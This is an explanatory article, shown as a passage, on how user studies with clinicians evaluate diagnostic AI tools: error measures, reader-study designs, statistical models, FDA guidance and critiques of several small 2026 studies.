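# How user studies with clinicians evaluate AI diagnostic tools: efficiency, perceived usefulness and sources of error

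## What is a user study of a diagnostic AI tool, and what does it measure?

A user study of a diagnostic AI tool is an experiment in which clinicians judge patients' cases with and without the tool, and researchers compare the results. These tools are a type of clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians information or advice about a patient before they make a decision. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists alerts and reminders, clinical guidelines, ready-made sets of orders and diagnostic support as examples in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Older programs followed rules that people had written, whereas AI tools learn patterns from large collections of past cases.

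Mammogram software is an everyday example of a diagnostic AI tool. When a radiologist opens a screening image, the program has already outlined a mass or a cluster of tiny calcium specks. The radiologist examines the outlined area, perhaps compares it with earlier images, and decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. According to Knowable Magazine, about three-quarters of the 1,400 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had cleared by early 2026 were for radiology. Other tools work on text. A physician types in a patient's history, and a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text, such as GPT-4) replies with a list of possible diagnoses.

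### Readers, cases and the four possible results

A reader is a clinician who judges cases in a study. The word comes from radiology, where doctors read films, but it also applies to a general practitioner working through written histories. A case is one patient's image, record or written description, judged as a unit. An unaided reading is the reader's judgment of a case without the tool, and an aided reading is the judgment with it. Researchers compare both with a reference standard, the answer they count as correct. This may be a biopsy result, what happened to the patient later, or the agreement of a panel of experts.

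Each reading can then have one of four results. The table shows invented counts for one reader who judges 200 cases without the AI tool. The disease is present in 50 of them.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader reports disease | 40 (true positives) | 15 (false positives) | 55 |
| Reader reports no disease | 10 (false negatives) | 135 (true negatives) | 145 |
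| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

A false positive is a report of disease that is absent, and a false negative is a missed disease. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the reader catches, so a reader who catches 40 of 50 has a sensitivity of 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader correctly clears, so if the same reader clears 135 of 150, specificity is 90%. In this example, 15 of the reader's 55 alarms are false. Sensitivity and specificity alone don't determine that share, because it also depends on how common the disease is among the cases.

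Accuracy, the share of all readings that are correct, is 175 of 200, or 87.5%. It can be misleading, because a reader who called all of these patients healthy would still score 75% while missing every case of disease.

Suppose the same reader now goes through the cases with a tool, catches 44 of the 50 diseased cases and raises 24 false alarms. Sensitivity rises to 88% and specificity falls to 84%. The reader misses four fewer diseased cases but makes 30 errors in total, up from 25. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a missed disease is than a needless test, which can't be determined statistically.

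Readers also differ in how readily they judge a case to be diseased, and those who do so more readily tend to have higher sensitivity but lower specificity. Researchers therefore often ask readers to rate their suspicion, for example from 1 to 100, and calculate sensitivity and specificity at every possible cut-off. Plotting these pairs gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a reader who rates every diseased case above every healthy one. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), written for makers of software that marks suspicious areas on images, recommends including a summary of this curve in the main analysis, together with sensitivity and specificity at the cut-off where a clinician would act.

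### Why the tool's own accuracy does not settle the matter

Researchers can also run the software on the cases without a clinician and fill in the same table, which gives the software's standalone accuracy. In use, though, a clinician has to look at the output, believe it and act on it, and an accurate tool can fail to help the patient at any of these steps.

Clinicians may not read an AI tool's output closely or act on it. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, watched 12 clinicians work through complicated written cases with access to a language model. The clinicians gave the model plenty of detail, then skimmed its answer for one cue that confirmed what they thought and moved on. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a review of 54 randomised trials, describes a system that flagged many more possibly missing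 diagnoses than standard practice did. Clinicians accepted few of its alerts, and the quality of care did not measurably improve.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine. Some could use a language model on the test cases, and the others had only their conventional resources. Access to the model did not significantly improve the physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model on its own scored higher than both groups.

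Physicians who use a diagnostic tool sometimes gain part of its advantage over them. In *RareLens*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a system for rare diseases on 1,287 cases with 23 physicians. The task at the first stage was to notice, from history and examination alone, that a patient might have a rare disease. Sensitivity was 78% for the system alone, 37% for unaided physicians and 57% for physicians with the system's advice, so the advice closed a little under half of the gap between unaided physicians and the system.

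A small study of children's abdominal X-rays had mixed results. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* reports that the software caught 81.7% of cases of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next, while three radiologists caught 49.7% on their own. With the software's help the radiologists caught no more cases (47.6%), but their specificity rose from 77.1% to 93%, higher than the software's own 81.7%. Most of that increase came from one radiologist who had been raising many false alarms. With only three readers, the results could easily differ in another group, but nobody could have predicted this pattern from the software's standalone figures.

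AI tools can still help clinicians. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* pooled 17 studies and found a sensitivity of 87% with AI and 73% without, at almost the same specificity. A clinician and a tool together can in principle do better than either alone. In an interview with Knowable Magazine, Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz imagines a tool that detects 95% of lung nodules while radiologists detect 90%, and points out that the radiologist will catch some of the 5% the tool missed. If radiologists caught 90% of those and never rejected a correct mark from the tool, the pair would find 99.5% of nodules, but the second condition is the difficult one.

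For these reasons, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, recommend measuring the clinician alone, the AI alone and the two together. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 88 studies of diagnostic tasks. Of these, 67 compared clinicians with and without AI, but only 36 of the 67 also reported results for the AI alone. In the other 31, readers cannot directly tell whether a disappointing result came from a weak tool or from a good tool that clinicians ignored.

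### Time, opinion and error

Most of what these studies measure falls into three families, and each has its own ancestry.

Measures of time and effort come from usability research, the branch of computing that studies how people carry out tasks with a system. The international standard ISO 9241-11 defines usability by how effectively, how efficiently and with how much satisfaction people reach their goals. Studies of diagnostic tools usually measure efficiency in minutes per case, sometimes adding a questionnaire on mental workload, the effort a task seems to demand. Usability researchers also use qualitative methods. Rahdari and colleagues, for example, had clinicians think aloud, saying what they were doing and why as they worked. Such methods can reveal work that researchers miss or misattribute when they only measure time. Strong and colleagues point to checking outputs, handling false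 alarms and explaining the software to coworkers.

Surveys of users' opinions came from research on office computing in the 1980s, when researchers wanted to know why employees didn't use good software. Fred Davis's 1989 technology acceptance model explained people's intention to use a system largely by two beliefs, that it is useful and that it is easy to use. Perceived usefulness, the extent to which users believe a tool improves their work, has been a standard questionnaire item ever since. Studies of clinical AI have also measured trust. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 20 measured clinicians' attitudes, and 11 of those measured trust.

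The study of errors grew out of radiology, more or less by accident. In the 1940s the US Veterans Administration wanted to know which type of chest film was best for finding tuberculosis in mass screening. Yerushalmy (1947), in *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis*, analysed the experiment, in which technicians X-rayed about 1,200 residents of a veterans' institution by four methods and five experts independently interpreted every set of films. Results varied more between experts than between types of film. On the same 1,256 large films, one reader called 56 positive and another 100. When one reader went through these films twice, 22% of those called positive the second time had been missed the first time.

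Yerushalmy also had no independent reference standard. Nobody knew which residents really had signs of tuberculosis, and the only way to find out was to use one of the methods under test. Yerushalmy therefore counted as positive the 61 cases that at least three of the five experts had called positive on the large film. By this standard, each of the other three methods missed the same 10%. Studies still use expert panels as the reference standard when no biopsy or similar test is available, and the experts' shared mistakes become part of the standard unnoticed.

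Lysen (2023), in *Errors and fallibility in radiology*, describes how these results shocked the profession and prompted repeat studies in Denmark and the Netherlands. Other doctors made such errors too, but radiology became known for them because it could count them more precisely. Any number of people can reread the same film, whereas a physical examination leaves nothing to recheck. Today's reader studies of AI tools grew out of this work.

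Most diagnostic studies now measure errors. Among 73 studies with quantifiable outcomes, Strong and colleagues found that 39 used accuracy as the main measure, 12 used sensitivity and 9 used time. Jackson and colleagues sorted outcomes into attitudes, performance and actions (such as how often a clinician switches to the tool's answer), and only 5 of their 45 studies measured all three. This is unfortunate because clinicians' actions connect their opinions of a tool to the errors they make with it.

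### Three ways of using a tool

Clinicians can use the same software at different points in their work. The FDA lists this timing, along with the number, size and shape of marks, among the factors that may affect clinical performance.

With concurrent use, the advice appears alongside the case. A mammogram, for example, opens with the software's outlines already drawn, or the reader can call them up at any time. This can shorten the search for abnormalities, but the reader may never form an opinion of the case independently of the software.

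The alternative is to hold the advice back until the reader has made a first judgment, which radiologists call second-reader use. In the rare-disease study by Chen and colleagues, each physician went through the whole case and committed to an assessment, then saw the system's output and could revise. Researchers like this arrangement because it records the reader's judgment before and after the advice. It is unlikely to save time, since the reader must review the advice on top of a full unaided reading. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* describes a program for finding lung nodules that can be used either way, as a second reader or during a single reading.

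*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which a language model gave either a first or a second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but clinicians working with the AI did not necessarily do better than the AI alone.

Triage software sorts cases before anyone reads them. It scans all incoming images and moves those that look urgent to the front of the queue, or sorts mammograms into those that two radiologists should read and those that need only one. The FDA treats triage software for radiology as a separate class of device, and studies of it tend to measure different things. For example, software that flags strokes may be judged by how long patients wait at a first hospital before an ambulance takes them to a specialist one. Triage errors also have different consequences, because a radiologist can dismiss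 a wrong outline on a mammogram, but a stroke that the software sends to the back of the queue may wait unseen.

### Laboratory, written cases and working clinics

In a laboratory reader study, clinicians judge a fixed set of past cases away from their patients. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* describes a typical example from Singapore. Radiologists read the mammograms of 500 women over six weeks without AI, took a month's break so that their memory of the cases could fade, then read the same mammograms in a new order over another six weeks with AI. A research assistant timed every case. The radiologists did not know that the set contained more cancers than a screening clinic would see.

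This kind of enrichment makes such studies affordable. The FDA accepts it but warns that it will probably make readers behave differently than they do in practice. A radiologist who sees a cancer every few cases may well be more alert than one who sees a handful in a thousand.

User studies of language models are usually randomised trials on written cases. Researchers randomly assign clinicians to use the tool or their usual resources, as Goh and colleagues did, and score their answers. Written cases suit diagnosis that depends on reasoning rather than on spotting something in an image. Their weakness is that someone has already picked out the relevant facts, and Rahdari and colleagues note that models do worse on long, disorderly notes than on curated summaries.

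Simulated consultations are somewhat closer to real practice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians had the right diagnosis among their top three in 78 of 120 consultations without AI (65%) and in 105 of 140 with it (75%).

A trial in a working clinic tests the tool on real patients, amid the usual interruptions. It gives the most direct evidence but needs the most participants. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* includes a randomised trial of mammography screening in which radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, while the reading workload fell by 44.3%. Detecting a difference of one cancer per 1,000 women requires tens of thousands of participants. Few studies of how clinicians use AI advice take place in real clinics. Of Jackson and colleagues'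 45 studies, 26 were surveys, in which clinicians typically answered questions about prepared cases, 17 took place in simulated or laboratory settings, and two observed clinicians at work.

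## How is a study designed so that a difference can be credited to the tool?

Clinicians may do better with a tool than without it for reasons unrelated to the tool. They may have warmed up by the time they use it, recognise patients they judged a week earlier, or happen to get the easier cases. Researchers try to rule out these explanations by deciding in advance who reads which cases, in what order and with what help.

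Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) faced most of these choices when they tested AICare, a program that estimates risks from patients' health records, with 16 clinicians. They presented the results in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* at CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction. The study is small and has gaps, but the paper includes enough detail to identify them.

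### AICare, from recruitment to result

AICare estimates a patient's risk of a bad outcome from the record of their visits and laboratory results. The outcome is death within a year for patients with kidney failure and birth before 37 weeks for women expecting twins. The clinician sees the estimate as a curve running through the patient's visits, next to a list of the values that contributed most and a short assessment written by a language model. This is forecasting more than diagnosis, but the study has the same parts as a diagnostic one, with a reader who judges a case and a reference standard, which here is what later happened to the patient.

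Zhu and colleagues recruited participants through professional contacts and paid them. Eight worked in the kidney department of a regional Chinese hospital. Another eight worked at a top-tier national hospital, five in the kidney department and three in obstetrics. The group ranged from medical students to chief physicians with more than 20 years' experience and included two nurses.

Each participant spent 60 to 75 minutes with a researcher in a quiet office. After a ten-minute tutorial, they judged ten real, anonymised cases from their own specialty, five with AICare and five with a static summary of the patient's record. Zhu and colleagues randomly assigned nine participants to use AICare for the first five cases and seven to use it for the last five. For each case, participants chose one of four risk bands, from 0–25% to 75–100%, and rated their confidence. The researchers counted the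 upper two bands as a prediction that the bad outcome would occur. After each set of five cases, participants filled in a standard questionnaire on mental workload.

The p-value in the table below is the probability of a difference at least this large if the tool made no difference at all.

| Measure | Participants analysed | Without AICare | With AICare | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental workload (0–100, lower is easier) | 16 | 47.5 | 41.6 | .023 |
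| Confidence (1–5) | 16 | 3.29 | 3.71 | .018 |
| Seconds per case | 12 | 113 | 118 | .774 |
| Accuracy | 8 | 62.5% | 72.5% | .619 |

Participants felt less burdened and more certain with AICare, but it is unknown whether they were faster or more accurate. Zhu and colleagues call accuracy comparable in the two conditions, but a p-value of .619 from eight people is weak evidence that it was equal. Each person judged five cases per condition, so individual scores could change only in steps of 20 percentage points. The average gain of ten points means 29 correct readings out of 40 instead of 25.

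The last two rows also rest on fewer people. Zhu and colleagues timed only the 12 participants with usable screen recordings. They knew the outcome of every case but scored accuracy only at the regional hospital, because they judged the other groups too small for a valid comparison. As a result, nobody outside the team can tell how accuracy changed among the other eight participants. They also did not choose a primary measure among the four. Testing four measures raises the chance of a false positive, so a cautious threshold would be .05 divided by four, or .0125, and neither of the two positive results meets it.

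The results for junior clinicians are the easiest to over-interpret because they come from only three people. The three juniors with usable recordings averaged 75 seconds per case with AICare and 111 without, a drop of about a third (p = .130). On accuracy, three juniors scored 60% with the tool and 73% without (p = .580). These results are weak evidence that the tool makes juniors hurry and get more cases wrong, since the fall in accuracy amounts to two readings out of 15. With three people, a paired test reaches p < .05 only if the average difference is 4.3 times its standard error, compared with 2.2 times for 12 people. Even if all three juniors shifted in the same direction, that would happen one time in four with a tool that had no effect.

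Results from three juniors can show that a large saving is possible for some people and give the next team a rough idea of how many participants to recruit, but they can't show what juniors in general do. It is also unclear who these three were. Zhu and colleagues define juniors as having five years' experience or less, and their participant list includes only one such person at the regional hospital, but their accuracy table counts three.

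### The same readers, in a different order

Clinicians differ a great deal, as the 1940s tuberculosis experiment showed. If one group uses a tool and a separate group does not, these differences affect the comparison. Zhu and colleagues avoided this by having each participant work with and without the tool.

Having each reader work both with and without the tool can make the estimate of its effect much more precise. Suppose readers' accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a reader's scores with and without the tool have a correlation of 0.8. If 16 readers are split into two groups of eight, one with the tool and one without, the standard error of the difference between the groups is 10 × √(2/8), or 5 points. If all 16 work both ways, each reader's difference has a standard deviation of 10 × √(2 × 0.2), or 6.3 points, and the average over 16 readers has a standard error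 of 1.6 points, about a third as large as with separate groups.

Separate groups still make sense when using the tool changes how people work afterwards. A physician who has seen a language model list eight possible diagnoses may list more of them on the next case without it. Goh and colleagues therefore gave the model to only one group of physicians. This design needs more participants but keeps the tool from influencing the unaided group.

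Readers who judge the same cases with and without the tool may remember them, so researchers insert a washout period between sessions. The FDA recommends at least four weeks, suggests that longer may be advisable, and asks for supporting data if the gap is shorter. The alternative is to use different cases in each condition, as Zhu and colleagues did with two sets of five patients. This avoids the memory problem and requires only one session, but one set may be easier than the other. Researchers therefore swap the sets, so that some participants read each set with the tool and others read it without. Zhu and colleagues report that they counterbalanced the case sets as well as the order.

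Counterbalancing the order limits how much practice and fatigue distort the comparison. If AICare had no effect on speed, but all 16 participants worked ten seconds faster per case in the second block because of practice, then having everyone use AICare second would make it appear to save ten seconds per case. Because nine used it first and seven used it second, the practice effects would nearly cancel, and AICare would appear 1.25 seconds slower per case. With equal groups, they would cancel completely.

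Counterbalancing does not remove order effects that depend on which condition comes first. A participant who starts with AICare may learn which laboratory values matter and keep looking at them in the unaided block, which would make the tool look less useful than it is. Zhu and colleagues compared trust in the system between the two orders and found almost identical scores (5.19 and 5.18 out of 7). This is reassuring about trust, but it does not show whether order affected time or accuracy.

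For tools that give advice alongside the case, the FDA describes a crossover that combines these precautions. Researchers randomly divide the cases into halves A and B. In the first session, each reader judges half A unaided and half B aided. After the washout period, each reader judges half A aided and half B unaided. Every reader therefore judges every case both ways, and anything peculiar to a session affects both conditions equally. This design adds noise, since a reader may judge the same case differently a month later by chance.

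If the tool is meant as a second reader, clinicians always judge each case first without it and then immediately with it. This design needs no washout period, and reader inconsistency hardly matters, but the aided judgment benefits from a second look at the case as well as from the tool. Readers who know that help is coming may also be less thorough the first time, which would inflate the tool's apparent effect. To counter this, the FDA suggests randomly selecting some cases that get no aided reading and telling the reader which ones only after the unaided judgment is final.

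### What the comparison group works with

Zhu and colleagues gave participants in the unaided condition the same demographics, visit history and laboratory results that AICare displayed, so access to more patient data cannot explain a difference between the conditions. However, the unaided condition used a static summary, whereas AICare provided both interactive charts and predictions. One resident found the trend curves more intuitive than tables, and a hospital could draw many of these curves without AI. A third condition, with the charts but without the predictions, would have shown how much of the lower workload came from each.

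A fair comparison depends on what clinicians do now. The FDA generally prefers a control group that reads the cases in the conventional way. For tools that act as a second reader, it also accepts double reading by two clinicians as the control. The choice matters because a tool that clearly helps one radiologist working alone may add little where two radiologists already read every mammogram.

Participants in these studies also know when they are using the new tool. A drug trial can give its control group a placebo, but a study can't hide a risk curve from the clinician reading it. Participants may therefore give the answers they think the researchers want, especially to questions about feelings. They would find it harder to raise their accuracy scores to please them. In the AICare study, a member of the research team ran each session, participants were recruited through professional contacts,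 and the two measures that improved were both self-reported.

Training participants before the study helps rule out the possibility that a tool performed poorly because people struggled with unfamiliar software. Zhu and colleagues used a fixed script and a sample case that was not among the ten study cases. They also warned participants that the predictions could be wrong, which may have made them more careful than ordinary users. The FDA recommends that readers practise on normal and abnormal cases from outside the test set, and with the rating scale if they don't use it at work. Readers who misunderstand the scale and give every suspicious case 90 out of 100 would distort the ROC curve.

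### Which cases, and whether the tool should be wrong

Adding extra diseased cases to a study's case set makes the study more practical, but it doesn't rule out other explanations for a difference. If five women in 1,000 have breast cancer, researchers need about 10,000 consecutive mammograms to obtain 50 cancers, but only a few hundred if they add extra cancers. Sensitivity and specificity can stay the same in such an enriched set, but the share of alarms that are false changes. For the imaginary reader in the previous section, with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, 27% of alarms were false when a quarter of patients were diseased. At five in 1,000, 96% of the same reader's alarms would be false.

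The FDA uses the term "context bias" for the effect of enrichment on readers' behaviour. It also accepts stress tests, in which researchers add unusually difficult cases, but warns that these tests can exaggerate the benefit of a tool that helps most on difficult cases.

Researchers also have to decide whether to include cases the tool gets wrong. Zhu and colleagues deliberately included some to see how clinicians would deal with disagreement. If the tool were right on every case, a reader who copied it without thinking would get a perfect score. On the ten cases from the regional hospital, AICare was right on eight, raised one false alarm and missed one death.

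The FDA, however, recommends against choosing cases according to how the device performs on them, because hand-picking its successes or failures would bias the estimate of its benefit in practice. The two positions are compatible when applied to different questions. Researchers who want to know the average benefit should use a representative sample of cases, so that the tool's errors occur at their usual rate. Those who want to know what happens after wrong advice need many more errors than such a sample contains, and should report the results for those cases separately.

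The AICare study is too small for the second purpose. The tool made two wrong predictions among ten cases, and each participant saw only half the cases with the tool, so the eight participants scored for accuracy produced about eight aided readings with wrong advice. Zhu and colleagues also describe the cases inconsistently. They list five deaths among the ten, but the sensitivity and specificity they report for AICare (two-thirds and six-sevenths) are only possible with three deaths and seven survivors.

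### Why readers and cases are both samples

Researchers run a study with 16 clinicians to learn about clinicians and patients in general. The clinicians and patients in the study are both samples, so the result depends partly on which ones happen to be included. Treating each reading as independent evidence ignores this and can lead researchers to mistake chance for an effect of the tool.

In a hypothetical study, four readers each judge 50 cases without a tool and, after a washout period, the same 50 with it.

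| Reader | Correct unaided | Correct aided | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 48 | +12 |
| B | 36 | 43 | +7 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| D | 40 | 39 | −1 |
| All | 152 of 200 | 170 of 200 | +18 |

Accuracy rises from 76% to 85%. If we treat the 200 readings per condition as independent, a standard test for two proportions gives p = .023. The average gain is still nine points if we use the four readers' changes as the data, but the gains vary so much between readers that p = .24.

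The second calculation is closer to the truth. Suppose the tool helps some clinicians and hinders as many others, so that its average effect is zero. A study that happens to recruit A and B will still find a gain. Adding cases then shrinks the pooled p-value, because the pooled calculation counts every extra case A reads as new evidence about clinicians in general, when it is only more evidence about A. The same problem arises with cases. If the software does unusually well on a few patients' scans, all the readers will improve on those patients together, so four readers improving on one of them are not four independent successes.

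Obuchowski and Rockette, two biostatisticians, published a model in 1995 that keeps these sources of chance apart. It begins with one accuracy score for each reader in each condition, for example the area under the reader's ROC curve:

Aᵢⱼ = μ + τᵢ + Rⱼ + (τR)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here Aᵢⱼ is the score of reader j in condition i (unaided or aided), and μ is the overall average. The study is trying to measure the condition effect τᵢ. Rⱼ is how much better or worse reader j is than the average reader, whatever the condition. The reader-by-condition term (τR)ᵢⱼ is how much more or less than average reader j gains from the tool. Readers A and D in the invented study differ in this term. The error εᵢⱼ covers chance variation in which cases were in the set, as well as reader inconsistency.

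These errors are correlated because everyone judged the same cases. The model has three covariances, which measure how strongly two errors vary together. C₁ is for the same reader in the two conditions, C₂ is for two different readers in the same condition, and C₃ is for two different readers in different conditions. C₂ is usually larger than C₃, because two readers who see the same case with the same software output have more sources of chance error in common than two readers when only one sees the output.

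If we subtract a reader's unaided score from the aided one, Rⱼ disappears, which is the algebra behind using the same readers twice. Write S for the variance of the reader-by-condition term, E for the variance of the error and J for the number of readers. The variance of the average difference between the conditions is then

(2/J) × [S + E − C₁ + (J − 1) × (C₂ − C₃)]

As the number of readers, J, grows, the contribution of S, E and C₁ shrinks towards zero, but a variance of 2 × (C₂ − C₃) remains because the cases are still the same.

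Suppose S is 0.0004, E is 0.0016, C₁ is 0.0008, C₂ is 0.0006 and C₃ is 0.0004, which are made-up but plausible values. The standard error of the difference is then 2.8 percentage points of accuracy with five readers and 2.1 with 50, and adding more readers can never bring it below 2.0. Keeping five readers but using four times as many cases cuts E and the covariances to a quarter. This lowers the standard error to 1.8 points, with less than half as many readings as the 50 readers needed.

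Pooling can be too cautious when readers benefit about equally from the tool, because it ignores C₁, the advantage of having each reader judge the same cases twice. It risks exaggerating the evidence when readers respond differently to the tool, and in small studies nobody can tell beforehand whether they will.

Zhu and colleagues analysed results by participant instead of pooling readings. This treats the clinicians as a sample, but it doesn't account for how the results might have differed with another ten patients.

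### Two small studies and two kinds of test

Two other studies from 2026 show how much the choice of test matters. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From routine full-spine radiographs to decision-oriented Risser stratification*, studied adolescents with scoliosis, a sideways curve of the spine. Treatment depends partly on how much the patient still has to grow, which surgeons estimate from the top edge of the pelvis on an X-ray. The software sorts patients into those with substantial growth left and those who are nearly or fully mature.

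Three spine surgeons judged 50 X-rays without the software, then judged them again with it at least seven days later. Three other surgeons had set the reference standard. Wang and colleagues then tested each reader separately.

| Reader | Accuracy unaided | Accuracy aided | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years' experience | 86% | 88% | 1.000 |
| 5 years' experience | 78% | 88% | .125 |
| 3 years' experience | 72% | 86% | .039 |

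The study used McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where a reader's two answers differ in correctness. The p-value of .039 fits a reader who corrected eight earlier mistakes with the software and got one previously correct case wrong. This is reasonable evidence about the least experienced surgeon on X-rays like these, but a test on one person can't show how other junior surgeons would vary. A paired t-test on the three changes of 2, 10 and 14 points instead gives p = .13.

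All three surgeons were also about 10 to 12 seconds faster per case with the software, a difference consistent enough to pass a reader-level test. However, although Wang and colleagues call the design a crossover, every reader worked unaided first, so practice at the task or memory of some of the X-rays from a week earlier would produce the same difference. No statistical test can separate these explanations, but having some of the readers start with the software would have helped a great deal.

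Ghahroudi, Ahmadinejad and colleagues (2026), in *Development and evaluation of a deep incremental learning system*, tested mammography software with four radiologists in Tehran. The team drew 40 examinations from three collections and ran the software on half of them. Each radiologist assigned every examination a category for the suspicion of cancer. The team did not tell the radiologists what proportion of the examinations showed cancer, or that it was comparing time and accuracy, although an observer timed them with a stopwatch.

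Ghahroudi and colleagues compared four radiologists with and without the software, using one score per radiologist per condition and a paired t-test with three degrees of freedom. Average accuracy was 77% without the software and 80% with it (p = .656), while the software alone reached 90%. One radiologist rose from 80% to 100% and another fell from 75% to 65%. The 95% confidence interval for the change, calculated from the four radiologists' scores, runs from about 17 points worse to 23 points better. They conclude that the software maintained accuracy, but their data can't rule out a serious loss. Average interpretation time fell by 19.5% with the software (p = .020), and all four radiologists were faster.

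This is a better test than Wang and colleagues used if we want to know about radiologists in general, but the design is weaker. The radiologists read different examinations with the software than without it, and the published procedure does not include swapping the halves between radiologists. If the half read with the software happened to be easier, all four would have been faster on it, and their agreement would have counted in the t-test as evidence for the tool. In the model, C₂ would then be large and C₃ zero, and a t-test on the readers' differences does not account for this chance difference between the halves. Within each collection, the radiologists also read the unaided examinations first, after an orientation of only five minutes, so some of the time saved may be due to practice.

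The reference standard is another weak point. For 32 of the 40 examinations, it was the suspicion category from an existing mammography assessment rather than a biopsy result, so the study partly measures agreement with other radiologists.

### What the guidance asks for

The FDA lists the September 2022 version of its reader-study guidance as final, replacing a January 2020 version. Manufacturers may depart from its recommendations if they can satisfy the regulations another way. The guidance does not cover triage software, programs that only characterise a finding, or language models that suggest diagnoses from text.

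In this guidance the FDA recommends a study with multiple readers and multiple cases, preferably with every reader judging every case, which gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases. It asks manufacturers to fix the measures, the analysis and the criteria for success beforehand, and to justify the numbers of readers and cases. The confidence intervals should account for variation among readers and cases and, where applicable, for uncertainty in the reference standard. The readers should resemble the clinicians who will use the product, and should not include the experts who set the reference standard. The FDA also discourages reusing test cases, because developers who see the results may tune the next version to those cases.

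Neither of the two small studies would come close to meeting these recommendations, though neither was part of an application to sell a device. Manufacturers also have trouble meeting them. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that the FDA refused in April 2026 to exempt several kinds of radiology software from review before sale. For one type of device, the agency had at some point put on hold every application it cleared over several years, in each case partly because of shortcomings in the performance testing or its results. Many of these manufacturers had already had a similar product authorised.

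There is no equivalent yet for generative AI, including language models. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper to gather views on how to evaluate such devices before and after they reach the market. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). Some of its 26 questions are about a competency-based approach to evaluation before sale.

DECIDE-AI (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) is a guideline for reporting, rather than designing, early, small-scale evaluations of AI decision support in live clinical settings, the stage between laboratory testing and large trials. It has 17 AI-specific items and 10 general ones. Researchers should describe the intended users, how participants became familiar with the system, which version they used and any changes made during the study. They should also report errors and malfunctions, the system's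 ease of use, and how often and why users departed from its recommendations.

AICare's test took place in an office with past cases, so DECIDE-AI does not strictly apply, but it is still a useful checklist. Zhu and colleagues describe the participants, the training and the interface in detail. They list three DeepSeek language models as sources of the written assessments, and a switch between models partway through the sessions would be the kind of change researchers should report under DECIDE-AI. They do not report how often participants agreed with AICare's predictions. Without that figure, readers cannot tell whether the ten-point gain in accuracy came from participants who followed good advice or from participants who ignored the advice and happened to do better on those five cases.

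## How is efficiency measured, and do the tools save time?

Zhu and colleagues timed only 12 people, too few to tell whether AICare made clinicians faster. Other teams have timed thousands of readings, with results ranging from halved reading times to slightly longer ones. Much of that variation comes from differences in what the teams timed.

### When the clock starts and stops

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, tested software that draws a box around a suspicious lump and scores how likely it is to be cancer. Six radiologists judged stored images from 258 women, half of whom had cancer. The workstation timed each case from when it appeared until the radiologist submitted a cancer score and a decision on whether to recall the woman. During that time, the radiologist also had to draw a box around the lump. In the aided session, the software's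 box was already on the screen and the radiologist could adjust it instead of drawing one, so part of the time saved may have come from shortening a task that the study itself had set.

The measured reading time did not include scanning the patient, comparing the images with a mammogram or writing the report. Kwon and colleagues estimate that the whole examination takes 10 to 15 minutes. The median reading was three seconds shorter with the software, at most 0.5% of the examination, and they warn against applying their reading times to the whole examination.

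Measured reading times can also leave out the wait for the software. Yoon, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI*, timed six radiologists who were looking for colorectal cancer that had spread to the liver. A research assistant had run the software on every CT scan beforehand, so nobody waited for it. The team also excluded 15 patients whose scans the software failed to analyse. In a hospital, a radiologist would have discovered each failure and then read the scan without help.

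Wenderott, Krups and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of artificial intelligence implementation on efficiency in medical imaging*, reviewed 48 studies of imaging AI in routine clinical work. Some programs gave results in real time, while one for head CT took 3 minutes, one for lung lesions took 19 minutes, and one for eye scans took 21.4 hours. A delay matters in an emergency department, but not if the scan would have waited in a queue anyway.

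AI tools may save more time on writing reports than on reading images. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (2026), a study of chest X-rays in routine practice, found that the median time to generate a report fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds when the software supplied a draft. For normal X-rays it fell to 12 seconds. This is a real gain only if the radiologist still checks the draft against the X-ray. The unaided median was exactly 2 minutes for every group of radiologists, so those times may have been recorded only in whole minutes.

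Wrong alerts also take time to deal with, and reading time captures only part of it. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* cites a pilot study by Mehrizi and colleagues in which radiologists took 89 seconds to read a mammogram when the AI was wrong and they overruled it, compared with 79 seconds overall. If the radiologist accepts a wrong alert, the reading may be quick, but the extra time is spent later on a second opinion, another scan or a biopsy.

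Some researchers measure report turnaround time, which runs from the end of the scan until the report is final. Triage software can shorten it even when reading takes just as long. Wenderott and colleagues list an American hospital that used such software for chest CT. Average reading time there went from 26 minutes 30 seconds to 26 minutes 18 seconds, while turnaround time fell from 60 minutes to 48.

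### Who keeps the time

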